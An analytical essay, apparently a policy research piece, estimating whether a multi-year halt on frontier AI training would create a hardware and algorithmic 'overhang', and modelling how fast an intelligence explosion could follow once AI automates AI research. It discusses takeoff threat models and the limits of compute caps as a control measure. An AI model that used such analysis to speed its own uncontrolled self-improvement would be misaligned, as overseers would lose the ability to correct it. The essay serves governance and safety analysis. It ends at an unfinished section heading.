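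Anthropic's contracts are better evidence, because they would bind it during a halt. Its amended prospectus of 10 November lists $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About a quarter of the total was subject to conditions or termination rights in the version covered a week earlier by Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). Anthropic owes much of the rest whatever happens. KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reports that if Anthropic uses less than it promised to buy from Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference.

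These sums would keep purchases growing, but much more slowly than before. Anthropic spent just under $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of about $40 billion a year, and Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* shows this spending growing fourfold a year. The commitments due in the following 12 months come to $70.7 billion, less than twice the third-quarter rate. Those due before the end of 2030 come to $451.6 billion, or more than $100 billion a year. Anthropic would renegotiate or default on its contracts if its revenue fell far enough, although Broadcom has agreed to support much of the chip debt under certain conditions.

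Construction times also make continued growth likely at first. A one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so most projects under way at the start of a three-year halt would finish before it ended. If existing orders keep the world's stock of computing power growing 2.5-fold a year for two years, and spending on chips then levels off, the stock ends up about 11 times as large. That is an overhang of roughly one order of magnitude, or a year and a half of normal growth.

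That seems a reasonable central guess for a halt that began in late 2026 and let companies keep serving customers. A result anywhere from fivefold to 36-fold wouldn't be surprising. The full 64-fold would require buyers to speed up their purchases just as they lost one reason to buy, and 2.5-fold would require them to cancel many of their existing orders.

### Moving chips from customers to training

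A chip that is serving customers adds to the overhang risk only if its owner can switch it to training or research fairly quickly. A company can probably switch its own chips within days or weeks. Anthropic already runs its work on four families of chips across several cloud providers and uses its own software to assign work to them, though Forlini reports that the software took years to build.

Much of today's training also uses computing power much like serving customers does. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and developers adjust it to favour the successful attempts, so a large part of the work is running the model. AI agents that do research need the same kind of computing. Hardware that companies had built entirely to serve customers would therefore suit both reinforcement learning and AI research agents well.

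Whole data centres can change hands within months. In May 2026, xAI's parent company agreed to let Anthropic use Colossus 1, which has roughly 220,000 Nvidia chips, for both training and inference (IDC, *Anthropic, SpaceXAI, and the New Compute Race in AI*, 2026). Even chips still in their boxes when a halt ended wouldn't take long to start up. The cloud company CoreWeave needed about three months to install new hardware in early 2025, and only weeks by the end of that year.

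A single enormous training run on text would be harder to arrange, because it works best when the chips are close together. The largest known data centre has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, while chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million by the end of 2025. Developers can spread a run over several sites, but that takes extra engineering. During a halt, builders would also have less reason to concentrate chips in one place.

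Ownership is another obstacle. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, and that Google rents out many that its own AI lab might want. A developer that wanted more chips than its contracts allowed would have to outbid other customers, and one that used chips it would otherwise rent out would lose sales. Companies racing to be first after a halt might accept either cost.

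If these obstacles halved the share of chips that a company could put into its largest run, the overhang would shrink by 0.3 orders of magnitude. The two versions of the three-year halt differ by 1.4 orders of magnitude, so the best way to start narrowing the estimate is to find out what buyers have ordered and whether they could cancel it.

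## Estimate how much unused algorithmic progress would build up

Unused algorithmic progress is harder to measure than unused chips because it exists as code, unpublished results and untried ideas. It could build up in three ways during a halt in frontier training. Researchers might know of a better method but have no frontier run to use it in. They might have ideas that only a large experiment can test, in which case the good ones would emerge within months of the halt ending. Better prompts, better software tools or some further training might also get more out of existing models.

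### Measuring better methods

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress as the fall in the compute needed for a fixed result. If a developer needs 9 × 10²⁴ operations to reach a certain test score this year and only 3 × 10²⁴ next year, methods have improved threefold.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of Epoch AI's best-known estimate, compared 230 models and estimated that the compute needed for a given result was halving about every eight months, an efficiency gain of nearly threefold a year. With updated data, the 95 percent interval for that gain runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

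Newer estimates are no more certain. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 38 benchmarks on a single capability scale and estimated algorithmic progress at about sixfold a year. Their range ran from no progress to 50-fold, mainly because they were unsure how much extra compute raises capability. In February 2026 Anson Ho's best guess, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, was tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to 50-fold. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four estimates and got about 2.5-fold a year. The main input was the fall in compute needed to run a model of a given standard, which *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates at about threefold a year.

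These estimates rest on little data, because companies often keep their training compute secret and models soon reach the top scores on each benchmark. Comparing just two models can give an implausible rate of progress. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, training efficiency would improve by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million.

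The very high figures also tend to describe how fast others can copy the frontier. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, tracks the model that has reached each level of capability with the least training compute so far. One way to catch up with less compute is distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. An early distilled model kept 97 percent of the original's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute. Distillation reduces the compute needed to match the best model, but it doesn't produce a better one. A catch-up rate therefore shouldn't be used to estimate the jump a leading company could make after a halt. It is more useful for estimating how soon someone with few chips could build what only a frontier company can build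 today.

### Do better methods need bigger runs?

Most of these estimates assume that a better method saves the same share of compute at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by training small models of about 2 million to 29 million parameters. They compared a modern transformer (the design behind today's language models), a transformer without several of the improvements made since 2017, and an LSTM, the older design that transformers replaced.

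The two transformers improved with compute at nearly the same rate, so the later improvements gave roughly the same gain regardless of compute. All the measured gains of this constant kind came to less than tenfold. But the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9-fold at an easy target to 29-fold at a harder one, and extrapolating to a large 2023 training run gives about 350-fold. At that scale, a 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more training data added a further 3.7-fold. Together, the switch from LSTM to transformer and this correction made up 88 percent of the total 3,360-fold gain, counted in orders of magnitude. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had attributed only about 20 percent of the gains to the transformer.

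Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate about five orders of magnitude beyond the largest LSTM they trained, and they looked at nothing newer than 2023. But if they are roughly right, much of the measured progress is the growing benefit of an old invention. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gives an example in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). Suppose nobody had invented anything after the transformer, but companies had kept scaling it up, and its advantage over the LSTM had grown tenfold by 2025. The usual method would record a tenfold algorithmic gain even though the algorithms had stayed the same.

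During a halt, the largest runs would stop growing, and so would this apparent progress. It would resume when companies used their accumulated chips, but the hardware estimate already includes it. Anyone who knows how today's transformers improve with compute can predict what 11 times as much compute will do for them. Adding a separate algorithmic gain would count the same improvement twice.

Better training data might matter more than better model recipes. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took one published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on the combinations. Better data gave a 12-fold gain and better recipes a 3.7-fold gain, but the combined gain was only about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year. Data might matter less at the frontier, because large models can absorb poor text that would waste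 a small model's capacity. Most of the newer collections also come from the same crawl of the web, and people can improve the filtering only so many times. But a company could keep improving its data throughout a halt and check the results on small models.

### What it takes to find a method

A method that pays off mainly at large scale can still take little compute to discover. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) traced 36 innovations behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used in the papers that introduced them. About half would have been possible with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, or with only eight H100 chips. A quarter used a negligible number of operations. The transformer, the most scale-dependent improvement that Gundlach and colleagues found, was also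 among those that took less compute to invent, needing only one machine with eight older chips. Finding the mistake that was corrected in 2022, however, took many compute-intensive training runs.

Barnett counted only published experiments that worked, which leaves out any that closed companies kept secret. The compute behind a typical innovation has also grown about 2.5-fold a year, and on that trend it would reach 10²⁴ operations by 2028. But the largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A rule that only stopped training runs from growing would therefore still allow experiments a hundred times larger than the 2028 projection. Companies would also have more chips for experiments, since they couldn't use their new ones for a bigger final run.

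During the halt, researchers could not test their ideas at large scale. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described how many changes "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Other changes can look bad at small scale but work at large scale, and researchers could not discover this until the halt ended. A much lower compute cap, or a ban on experiments as well, would leave far more ideas untested.

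### The stock after three years

If most gains appear only at large scale, a training halt also slows algorithmic progress. Suppose methods have been improving threefold a year, and only 12 percent of that improvement (again in orders of magnitude) doesn't depend on scale. During the halt, methods would then improve 3^0.12 ≈ 1.14-fold a year, or 1.5-fold in three years. If small experiments are enough to find the gains, the threefold yearly trend continues, and unused progress reaches 3³ = 27-fold over the same period.

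The table combines each of three rates from the estimates above with the central guess for hardware, which is 11 times as much compute after three years. The last column shows how long the combined growth would normally take, with training compute growing fivefold a year and methods improving at that row's rate.

| Yearly gain from methods during the halt | Stock of methods after three years | Methods and chips together | Time that growth normally takes |
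|---|---|---|---|
| 1.14-fold (most gains need scale) | 1.5-fold | 16-fold | 1.6 years |
| 1.57-fold (small models, 2019–2025) | 4-fold | 43-fold | 1.8 years |
| 2.5-fold (pooled estimate) | 16-fold | 170-fold | 2.0 years |
| 3-fold (2024 estimate) | 27-fold | 300-fold | 2.1 years |
| 10-fold (Ho's best guess) | 1,000-fold | 11,000-fold | 2.4 years |

The stock of unused methods varies more than 600-fold between the first row and the last, but the time in the final column varies by less than a year, because methods that improve quickly during the halt would also have improved quickly without it. The assessor's view of how fast algorithms improve therefore affects the size of the jump more than it affects how much of the three-year delay the jump could undo.

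The estimate in the second row best matches the conditions of a halt, because Patel and Han compared methods at fixed amounts of compute. It is probably too low, since they left out reinforcement learning and improvements that only help large models. The tenfold rate is probably too high, since some of it reflects growing training runs. If a halt still allowed smaller experiments, a 4-fold to 27-fold buildup of unused progress seems reasonable. The buildup would be smaller if falling revenue forced companies to lay off researchers.

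The averages don't show the large risk of a single major advance during a halt. Gundlach and colleagues found one change as important as the transformer in the 11 years they studied. At that rate, a three-year halt would have roughly a one in four chance of including the next one. The transformer gave a gain of about 77-fold at the scale of 2017, which is more than the three-year gain from methods in most rows of the table.

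The danger also remains if research slows during the halt. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* treats undiscovered methods as a pool that researchers gradually use up. If a halt stops them while chips accumulate, more of the pool is left when takeoff begins, and AI systems doing research can then use it up quickly. The model's numbers are partly arbitrary, as its author says. But if later AI can find in months what would have taken people years, the overhang should also include methods that nobody found during the halt.

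### Getting more out of existing models

Using a trained model better can improve its performance as much as a much larger training run would. In a 2023 study that Epoch AI cites, Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated that individual methods of this kind usually matched a 5-fold to 30-fold increase in training compute. Training models to reason at length before answering matched about a tenfold increase on hard science and mathematics questions. On some benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, that was as big an improvement as the transformer. Reasoning models also cost more to run, so part of the gain comes from shifting compute from training to use.

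Whether these gains accumulate depends on the wording of the rule. If companies can keep improving their existing models, they will use most of the gains as they find them, so capabilities will rise during the halt and little will be left over at the end. If the rule freezes the models themselves, companies will have to postpone further training, but they could do it soon after the halt without starting a new frontier run. Prompts and tools are much harder to freeze, because anyone with a downloaded model can work on them.

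Multiplying the gains together would overstate the total. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, changes that were expected to multiply to a 21.7-fold gain gave only a 7.9-fold gain when combined, and methods for using existing models probably overlap as well. Some of these methods also need a strong enough model; training GPT-2 to reason, for example, would probably have achieved little. Developers may therefore run out of easy gains on a frozen generation of models well before the next generation makes more possible.

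### A new algorithm that needs few chips

The hardest case for a slower path is an algorithm that arrives late, when chips are plentiful, and needs hardly any of them. Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that AGI will come this way. He doesn't expect language models to become AGI, but he points to the human brain as evidence that another kind of algorithm can. He regards the cortex as one fairly uniform learning algorithm. Its design fits in a small genome, yet people have used it to invent farming, computers and rockets.

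Byrnes guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train an AGI of this kind from scratch and run it at human speed. He expects that going from the new approach's first impressive results to superintelligence would take between zero and 30 person-years of research and at most about two years. It might happen within a single training run. Tens of thousands of people and organisations could afford to try.

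The hardware overhang for such an algorithm already exists. At one copy per chip, the roughly 20 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2025 could run 20 million AGIs. If that total grew 11-fold during a three-year halt, the chips could run more than 200 million. That looks much worse, but even 20 million would probably be too many to control.

A halt would not necessarily cause this danger. If the algorithm will arrive in 2035 regardless of what happens to language models, the danger depends on how many chips exist then, and a halt would probably reduce that number. A halt would increase the danger if it moved people and money into the search for the algorithm. Byrnes worries about this because researchers who want to replace language models can present themselves as allies of people campaigning against those models. Barnett also thinks strict limits on compute could push researchers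 towards methods that need less of it. Byrnes still wants AGI to arrive later, to leave more time for safety research.

One objection is that someone would already have found such a valuable algorithm. Byrnes concedes that such late breakthroughs are rare, but points to wheeled suitcases and to the Riemann hypothesis, which had remained unproved despite a million-dollar prize. A proof came in November 2026, with the help of AI. That fits his claim that important ideas can stay hidden for a long time, but it also strengthens another objection, that language models will find the new algorithm themselves. Byrnes expected them to remain research tools, like search engines, and added that it wouldn't matter much if he was wrong, since the world after the discovery would be just as dangerous. It would matter for a slower path, though, because a halt that kept language models from becoming good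 researchers would then delay the new algorithm too.

Others expect the new approach to improve gradually. Advantages such as speed, size and easy copying could make up for its early weaknesses, so it could become useful well before it reached human level. Byrnes replies that something would then have to slow its progress from useful to superhuman, and he can't see what would. He finds some support in the history of language models. By 2026, matching GPT-2 cost $73 instead of about $43,000, a 600-fold fall in seven years. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* he suggests that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better data 8, tuning to the hardware 2.5 and better learning algorithms only 5. If the learning algorithms for language models got close to their best form that quickly, those for a new approach might too.

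Byrnes doesn't consider this strong evidence, and the transformer is evidence for the opposite conclusion. Inventing it took little compute, but its largest advantages appeared only after companies had spent years building bigger machines. The forecasts of November 2026 also make it more likely that language models will automate AI research before a rival approach matures, since he expected AGI to take 5 to 25 years. His scenario is still possible, and a cap on large training runs would do little to prevent it.

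### Telling the cases apart

The most direct test is to train models of several sizes with both old and new methods and see whether the gap widens as the models get larger. A run of 10²³ operations is about a thousandth the size of the largest training runs, so a government or a large company could repeat the work of Gundlach and colleagues at scales that matter more.

Epoch AI noted in February that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does. DeepSeek, one of the companies with fewer chips, itself developed 5 of the 17 innovations that Barnett traced in its model, although companies tend to cite their own work. Both findings suggest that much research would continue through a halt. The sign of Byrnes's scenario would be a system that isn't a language model doing intellectual work that language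 models can't do. He thinks such a system might appear less than two years before superintelligence, or in the same week.

Unused algorithmic progress is harder to observe than hardware. Chips come from a few factories, use a lot of electricity and appear in sales figures. A company can keep a better method in an internal document, and its own researchers may not know how much it helps until they try it in a large training run. A halt would make progress even harder to observe, because outsiders estimate it by comparing new models, and there would be no new frontier models to compare.

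An assessor could replace some of the missing evidence by having each company train a model of the same permitted size every year, using its best methods. If the models' scores rose as much as they used to when compute tripled, the company's methods would have improved threefold. The test would miss ideas that help only in larger runs, and a company could withhold its best methods.

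## Estimate how fast capabilities would catch up

On the central estimates, a three-year halt would leave companies with chips and methods worth about two years of normal progress. They couldn't use them all immediately, because a frontier training run takes months. If a company needed a year to plan, train and test a model that used all these chips and methods, AI would improve about twice as fast as usual during that year.

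Progress could be much faster if AI can do AI research by the time the halt ends. A company could then use its extra chips to run more AI researchers, and their discoveries would make every chip more productive. Progress could stay fast even after the company had used up everything that accumulated during the halt.

### How compute and researchers produce progress

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, estimates how long takeoff would last by dividing a distance by a speed. The distance is the increase in effective compute needed to go from AI that can do 20 percent of human cognitive work to AI that can do all of it. His best guess is 10,000 times, though he finds anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. For comparison, Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* puts the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4 at about 100 times.

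The speed comes from three quantities that multiply together:

effective compute of the largest run = software quality × computing per dollar × dollars spent

Because these factors multiply, their growth rates in orders of magnitude add up. Davidson first estimated that human effort alone would add about half an order of magnitude a year, which gives eight years for the whole distance. A more careful simulation of human effort gave 12 years. He then assumed AI would do part of the work as it improved, which would speed up research on software and chips and grow the economy, so companies could pay for bigger training runs. That cut the time to five years. When he sampled the uncertain inputs thousands of times instead of using one best guess for each, the median fell to about three years.

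A hardware overhang already appears in this model. In most simulations that take less than a year, the distance is short and the largest training run uses a small share of the world's chips, so a company can cover most of the distance by buying or renting more. A halt has a similar effect. The central estimates for a three-year halt were 43 to 300 times as much effective compute, or 40 to 60 percent of Davidson's best-guess distance.

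The model's dates are outdated. Its median for AGI was 2043, but compute and methods have both improved faster than Davidson expected. According to the AI Futures Project, the model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data. The model also leaves out delays between developing an AI system and using it.

The AI Futures Project's own model describes AI research in more detail, as a stream of experiments. Human or AI programmers write the code, and the company's chips run it. How much the company learns from each experiment depends on "research taste", the ability to choose a direction, pick experiments and interpret the results. The company uses what it learns to improve its software. Better software and more training compute produce a stronger model, which has better taste and writes code faster.

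The model divides this loop into three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding, and the stage ends with the Automated Coder. In the second, AI's research taste rises to the level of the best human researcher. In the third, the research no longer needs humans, and the only limits are chips, time and how good software can get. Faster coding helps less and less, because the company runs out of chips for experiments before it runs out of code to test. In the fastest simulations, most of the acceleration therefore comes from better taste.

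### When progress speeds itself up

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) hold compute constant and ask how much AI can improve through better software alone. They start at the point where a company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AIs that each think 30 times as fast. That gives the company 900 times as much research labour, but they expect its software to improve only about 8 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a range of 2 to 32. The gain is smaller because parallel copies duplicate each other's work and share the same chips for experiments.

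Whether software progress then speeds up or slows down depends on the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times software doubles in quality when the total research effort so far doubles. Software has doubled in quality when an improvement is worth as much as running twice as many copies of the AI. If r is above 1, progress accelerates because each doubling adds enough AI labour for the next to arrive sooner. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady exponential rate, and if r is below 1, it slows down.

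Davidson and Houlden get this condition from an equation for the growth rate of software:

growth rate of S ∝ S^(λα − β) × C^(λ(1 − α))

S is software quality and C is the compute available for experiments. α is the weight of labour in research, and compute has the remaining weight. λ is below 1 because some effort is duplicated, and β measures how much harder improvements become to find as software gets better. r equals λα/β, which is 1.2 at their median values of 0.6 for λ, 0.5 for α and 0.25 for β. Their range for r is 0.4 to 3.6.

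An r of 1.2 adds little speed beyond the initial jump in labour. Davidson and Houlden assume that software had been doubling every three months, so an eightfold speed-up shortens that to about 11 days. With the median inputs, the doubling time then falls only to about 10 days before progress slows again as software nears its limits. Overall, they give about a 60 percent chance that software alone would compress more than three years of normal AI progress into one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten.

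Their value for r also depends on a series of rough adjustments. They started with an estimate of 1.4 from computer vision and doubled it, because better training methods make AI more capable as well as cheaper. Prompts, tools and further training raised it to 4. They then lowered it to 3 and then 1.7, because their scenario has no growth in compute, and finally to 1.2, because they expect returns to worsen by 2030. Each adjustment is larger than the difference between 1.2 and 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that the underlying data comes from years when companies were adding chips very quickly, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the chips.

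The AI Futures Project uses a similar condition, with research taste instead of the number of researchers. In its December 2025 results with Lifland's inputs, better taste alone made each doubling of research speed arrive sooner than the last in 38 percent of simulations. In the median case, each doubling took 20 percent longer than the last. Takeoff could still be quick, because the model also lets compute grow. Lifland, who thought the model left out some ways to go faster, gave a 60 percent chance of reaching superintelligence within three years of the Automated Coder.

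### Ten times the compute, five times the speed

The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast, Davidson reports in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. He applies this estimate to Plan A, the project's proposal for an international agreement. Under Plan A, the world's compute would grow about 100-fold from 2030 to 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040.

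A 100-fold increase is two tenfold steps, so the intelligence explosion would go 5 × 5 = 25 times as fast. If it would otherwise have taken a year, it would now take about two weeks. A 10,000-fold increase is four steps, so the explosion would go 5⁴ = 625 times as fast and take about 14 hours.

The rule means that speed grows with compute to the power of 0.7, since 10^0.7 is about 5. Davidson and Houlden's equation can give a much smaller exponent. If extra chips only allow more experiments, the exponent is λ(1 − α), or 0.3 with the median values, and ten times the compute doubles the speed. But once AIs do the research, ten times the chips can also run ten times as many AI researchers. Labour then grows along with compute, the exponents on labour and compute add up to λ, and ten times the compute gives about four times the speed.

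Human researchers expect extra chips to help much less. In interviews for the AI 2027 forecast, which Davidson and Houlden cite, AI researchers thought they would progress 40 percent more slowly with a tenth of the compute. By the same ratio, ten times the compute would make them about 1.7 times as fast, an exponent of 0.22. The table applies each exponent to a takeoff that would otherwise have taken a year. The first column of results uses 11 times the compute, the central estimate for a three-year halt.

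| Assumption (exponent) | Speed-up from 10 times the compute | The year with 11 times | With 100 times | With 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human researchers' own guess (0.22) | 1.7-fold | 7 months | 4 months | 7 weeks |
| Extra chips only run experiments (0.3) | 2-fold | 6 months | 3 months | 3 weeks |
| Gan's square root (0.5) | 3-fold | 4 months | 5 weeks | 4 days |
| Extra chips also run AI researchers (0.6) | 4-fold | 3 months | 3 weeks | 35 hours |
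| AI Futures Project's rule (0.7) | 5-fold | 10 weeks | 2 weeks | 14 hours |

After a three-year halt, the choice of exponent changes the estimate about threefold, and uncertainty about how many chips would accumulate matters roughly as much. After a 10,000-fold buildup, the choice of exponent changes the estimate 80-fold, so forecasts for very long pauses depend almost entirely on an exponent that nobody has measured under such conditions.

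The table probably overstates the speed-up, even if the exponents are right. A company that never stopped would also have added chips during its year of takeoff, and a faster takeoff leaves less time to add them. That is why quadrupling the compute cut Gan's 18-month takeoff only to 11 months, rather than the 9 expected from doubling the speed. With 11 times the compute, the same equations give about seven and a half months, compared with five and a half from simple division.

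The first two rows are the better guide if a halt ends before AI can do most of the research, because companies would have more chips but roughly the same number of people to think of experiments. The last two rows apply if AI can do most of the research by the time the halt ends or soon afterwards.

### Some steps take time

A commenter under *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objected that compute is not the only input to progress. If researchers must wait a week to see whether an attempt worked, having more chips doesn't shorten the wait. They might find ways around most such waits, but compressing a year of progress into a day would require getting around nearly all of them immediately, with no time to test the workarounds.

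If a tenth of the year's work is waiting that extra chips can't shorten, that part takes about five weeks. If the other nine tenths go 25 times as fast, they take another two weeks, and the takeoff lasts seven weeks instead of two. If they go 625 times as fast, they take half a day, but the takeoff still lasts more than five weeks. This limit, known as Amdahl's law, reduces the 600-fold speedup far more than a 5-fold one.

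The most obvious delay is training. Another commenter under the same post argued that today's language models learn deep new skills only when a company trains the next model, and that this takes far longer than generating ideas. An AI that thinks 100 times as fast as a person but has to wait months to learn anything difficult may not do original research any faster. This objection would be much weaker if models could learn such skills as they worked.

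Davidson and Houlden tested a version of their model in which companies use some of their software improvements to make training runs shorter. The chance of fitting three years of progress into one hardly changed. This version assumes that training can keep getting shorter as fast as progress requires, so it can't show what would happen if some training runs had a minimum length.

The AI Futures Project found a larger effect. In August, Lifland and colleagues began simulating the leading company's training runs explicitly, because a discovery helps only after someone has trained a model with it. This change made takeoffs somewhat slower and very fast ones less likely. Halstead went further and assumed a 25 percent chance that unknown delays would keep takeoff, from the Automated Coder to AI that beats top human experts, from taking less than six months. He reasoned that the group had overlooked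 retraining time until recently and might have overlooked other things.

These objections seem strong enough to rule out "a single day" as a forecast. A takeoff of a few months is harder to dismiss because it allows time for several rounds of training, especially if companies use their spare chips to finish each run sooner.

### Can research labour replace compute?

People who doubt that an intelligence explosion is possible often argue that AI researchers would run out of chips for experiments. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. When σ is zero, research needs labour and compute in fixed proportions, so extra researchers achieve nothing without extra chips. When σ is above 1, plentiful labour can make up for scarce compute. Davidson and Houlden assume that σ equals 1.

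Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of σ for frontier AI companies and got opposite answers from two versions of their model. In the basic version, labour and compute are good substitutes. The alternative version accounts for important experiments getting bigger as frontier models do, and its estimate of σ is about zero. They had little data on wages or research compute, so their results can't show which version is right.

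Later work hasn't settled the question either. A calculation in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives compute about two thirds of the weight in research, which cuts the returns to AI labour roughly threefold and puts them below 1. But *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* lists several ways to get by with fewer chips: AI researchers could learn more from small experiments, make experiments cheaper, or work on problems that need few or no experiments.

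Even a σ just below 1 imposes a limit. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through a case where σ is about 0.83, in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent AIs would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. A commenter on the article's Alignment Forum post objected that the formula treats labour and compute alike, so it also limits what compute can do for a fixed staff. AI researchers whose only compute was a man with an abacus could have used it to "prove" that modern chips would make them only a few times faster. The compute available for experiments has varied by about eight orders of magnitude, and it is hard to believe that one such formula holds across that range.

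The bottleneck argument is much less reassuring about an overhang than about AI companies that are short of chips, because a large stock of unused chips would remove the bottleneck. Forethought gives the example of a world where scarce compute would have prevented an intelligence explosion, but the compute accumulated during a pause makes one possible.

The value of σ may not affect the speed-up much. If a company gets ten times as many chips and uses them in the same way as before, it can run ten times as many AI researchers and ten times as many experiments. The ratio of researchers to experiments stays the same, so it doesn't matter how well one can replace the other. Total research input grows tenfold in any of the standard formulas. Only the penalty for working in parallel, λ, reduces the gain, which is why the exponent came to λ earlier.

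Whitfill and Wu's alternative version needs one qualification. If the experiments that matter are as large as the biggest training runs, more chips help only while those runs stay the same size, as they would during a halt. A company with 11 times as many chips as before could then do 11 times as many experiments at the old frontier, but it would lose that advantage once its largest runs were 11 times as big.

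### How much of AI research is automated now

Estimates of how much AI speeds up coding and AI research vary widely. According to Lifland and colleagues, a METR study found that AI made developers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated a factor of 1.7 for all AI research labour. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated a factor of about 4 for coding, up from 1.25 seven months earlier. Staff probably overestimate the speed-up, but their bias would have to have grown very quickly to explain the whole rise.

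AI systems are also starting to show research taste. The US think tank IFP describes an experiment in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested hypotheses on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97 percent, while two human researchers improved it by 23 percent in a similar time. Halstead cites preliminary results in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on tests of research taste, though only on tasks with checkable answers.

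Faster work doesn't automatically mean faster progress. IFP noted in August 2026 that Epoch AI's benchmarks showed no recent acceleration in AI capabilities, while Anthropic's benchmarks showed a new, higher trend. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. This newer evidence points to a real acceleration, though at only one company.

Tadepalli offers one explanation for why large gains in coding can produce small gains in progress. Research consists of many tasks that depend on each other, so the tasks only humans can do hold up the rest. Making AI more efficient adds copies to work on tasks AI can already do, while making it more capable leaves fewer tasks to humans. After a halt, a company could use spare chips to run more copies of its existing model within days, but it would take months to produce a more capable one.

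METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) forecast in February that AI would do more than 99 percent of AI research by late 2032. The AI Futures Project's November forecast puts a Superhuman AI Researcher much earlier, in 2027. If that forecast is roughly right, a three-year halt beginning now would start shortly before AI could take over the research. Companies might then need only one new generation of models after the halt to move from the slow rows of the table to the fast ones.

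### A software pause while investment grows

In *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, Riché quantifies the danger of leaving AI researchers a large pool of undiscovered methods. In the model, AI capability is the sum of investment, hardware efficiency and software efficiency, each measured in orders of magnitude. Takeoff starts when the sum reaches 36, so if investment has contributed more by then, software efficiency has contributed less and more methods remain undiscovered.

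The number of AI researchers grows too, because the chips from a training run that costs 100 times as much can run ten times as many copies of the model. Riché takes the square root of ten to allow for diminishing returns, and so estimates that the software search would be about three times as fast. That corresponds to an exponent of 0.25, near the bottom of the range in the table.

When Riché made investment grow three times as fast before takeoff, the maximum speed of takeoff rose from 24 to 52 orders of magnitude a year. Without the extra AI researchers, it rose only from 25.5 to 28. Riché argues that a pause on software research would have much the same effect as faster investment.

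Riché says that the relative change in speed matters more than the absolute numbers, so the speeds are not literal forecasts. For comparison, effective compute has recently grown by about one order of magnitude a year. The model also gives the maximum speed, which might last only a short time. It is more useful for showing that banning software research without limiting chips could make takeoff faster, even if the ban delayed it.

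### The inputs worth measuring

The penalty for working in parallel, λ, may matter more than r to the effect of an overhang, because λ determines how much extra chips would speed up takeoff, while r largely determines how fast takeoff would be without them. Davidson and Houlden say they know of no good evidence for their λ value of 0.6. With 11 times the compute, research would be 2.6 times as fast if λ were 0.4, and almost 7 times as fast if it were 0.8.

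AI companies could measure this directly. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing what they achieve. The trial could also vary the number of AI agents on each team. If a team with ten times the chips and ten times the agents made progress four times as fast, that would support an exponent of 0.6. The trial would have to last long enough for teams to run out of easy ideas, and even then, the result for a tenfold increase might be weak evidence about a 10,000-fold one.

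The shortest possible time between an idea and a trained model that uses it would be easier to find out, since companies already know how long their experiments and training runs take. If that time stayed at three months however many chips they used, they could produce only about four generations of models a year.

Forecasts of when takeoff starts are sensitive to their inputs. METR found that changing one input in the AI Futures Project's model, whether each doubling of coding task length gets easier than the last, could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR recommended measuring how much AI speeds up researchers instead, and the AI Futures Project has since given that method the most weight. Repeated trials that randomly assign AI access, and include people who would rather not work without it, would show whether a halt is likely to end before or after AI can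 use the spare chips to do research.

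## Test the claim that faster progress now prevents a jump later

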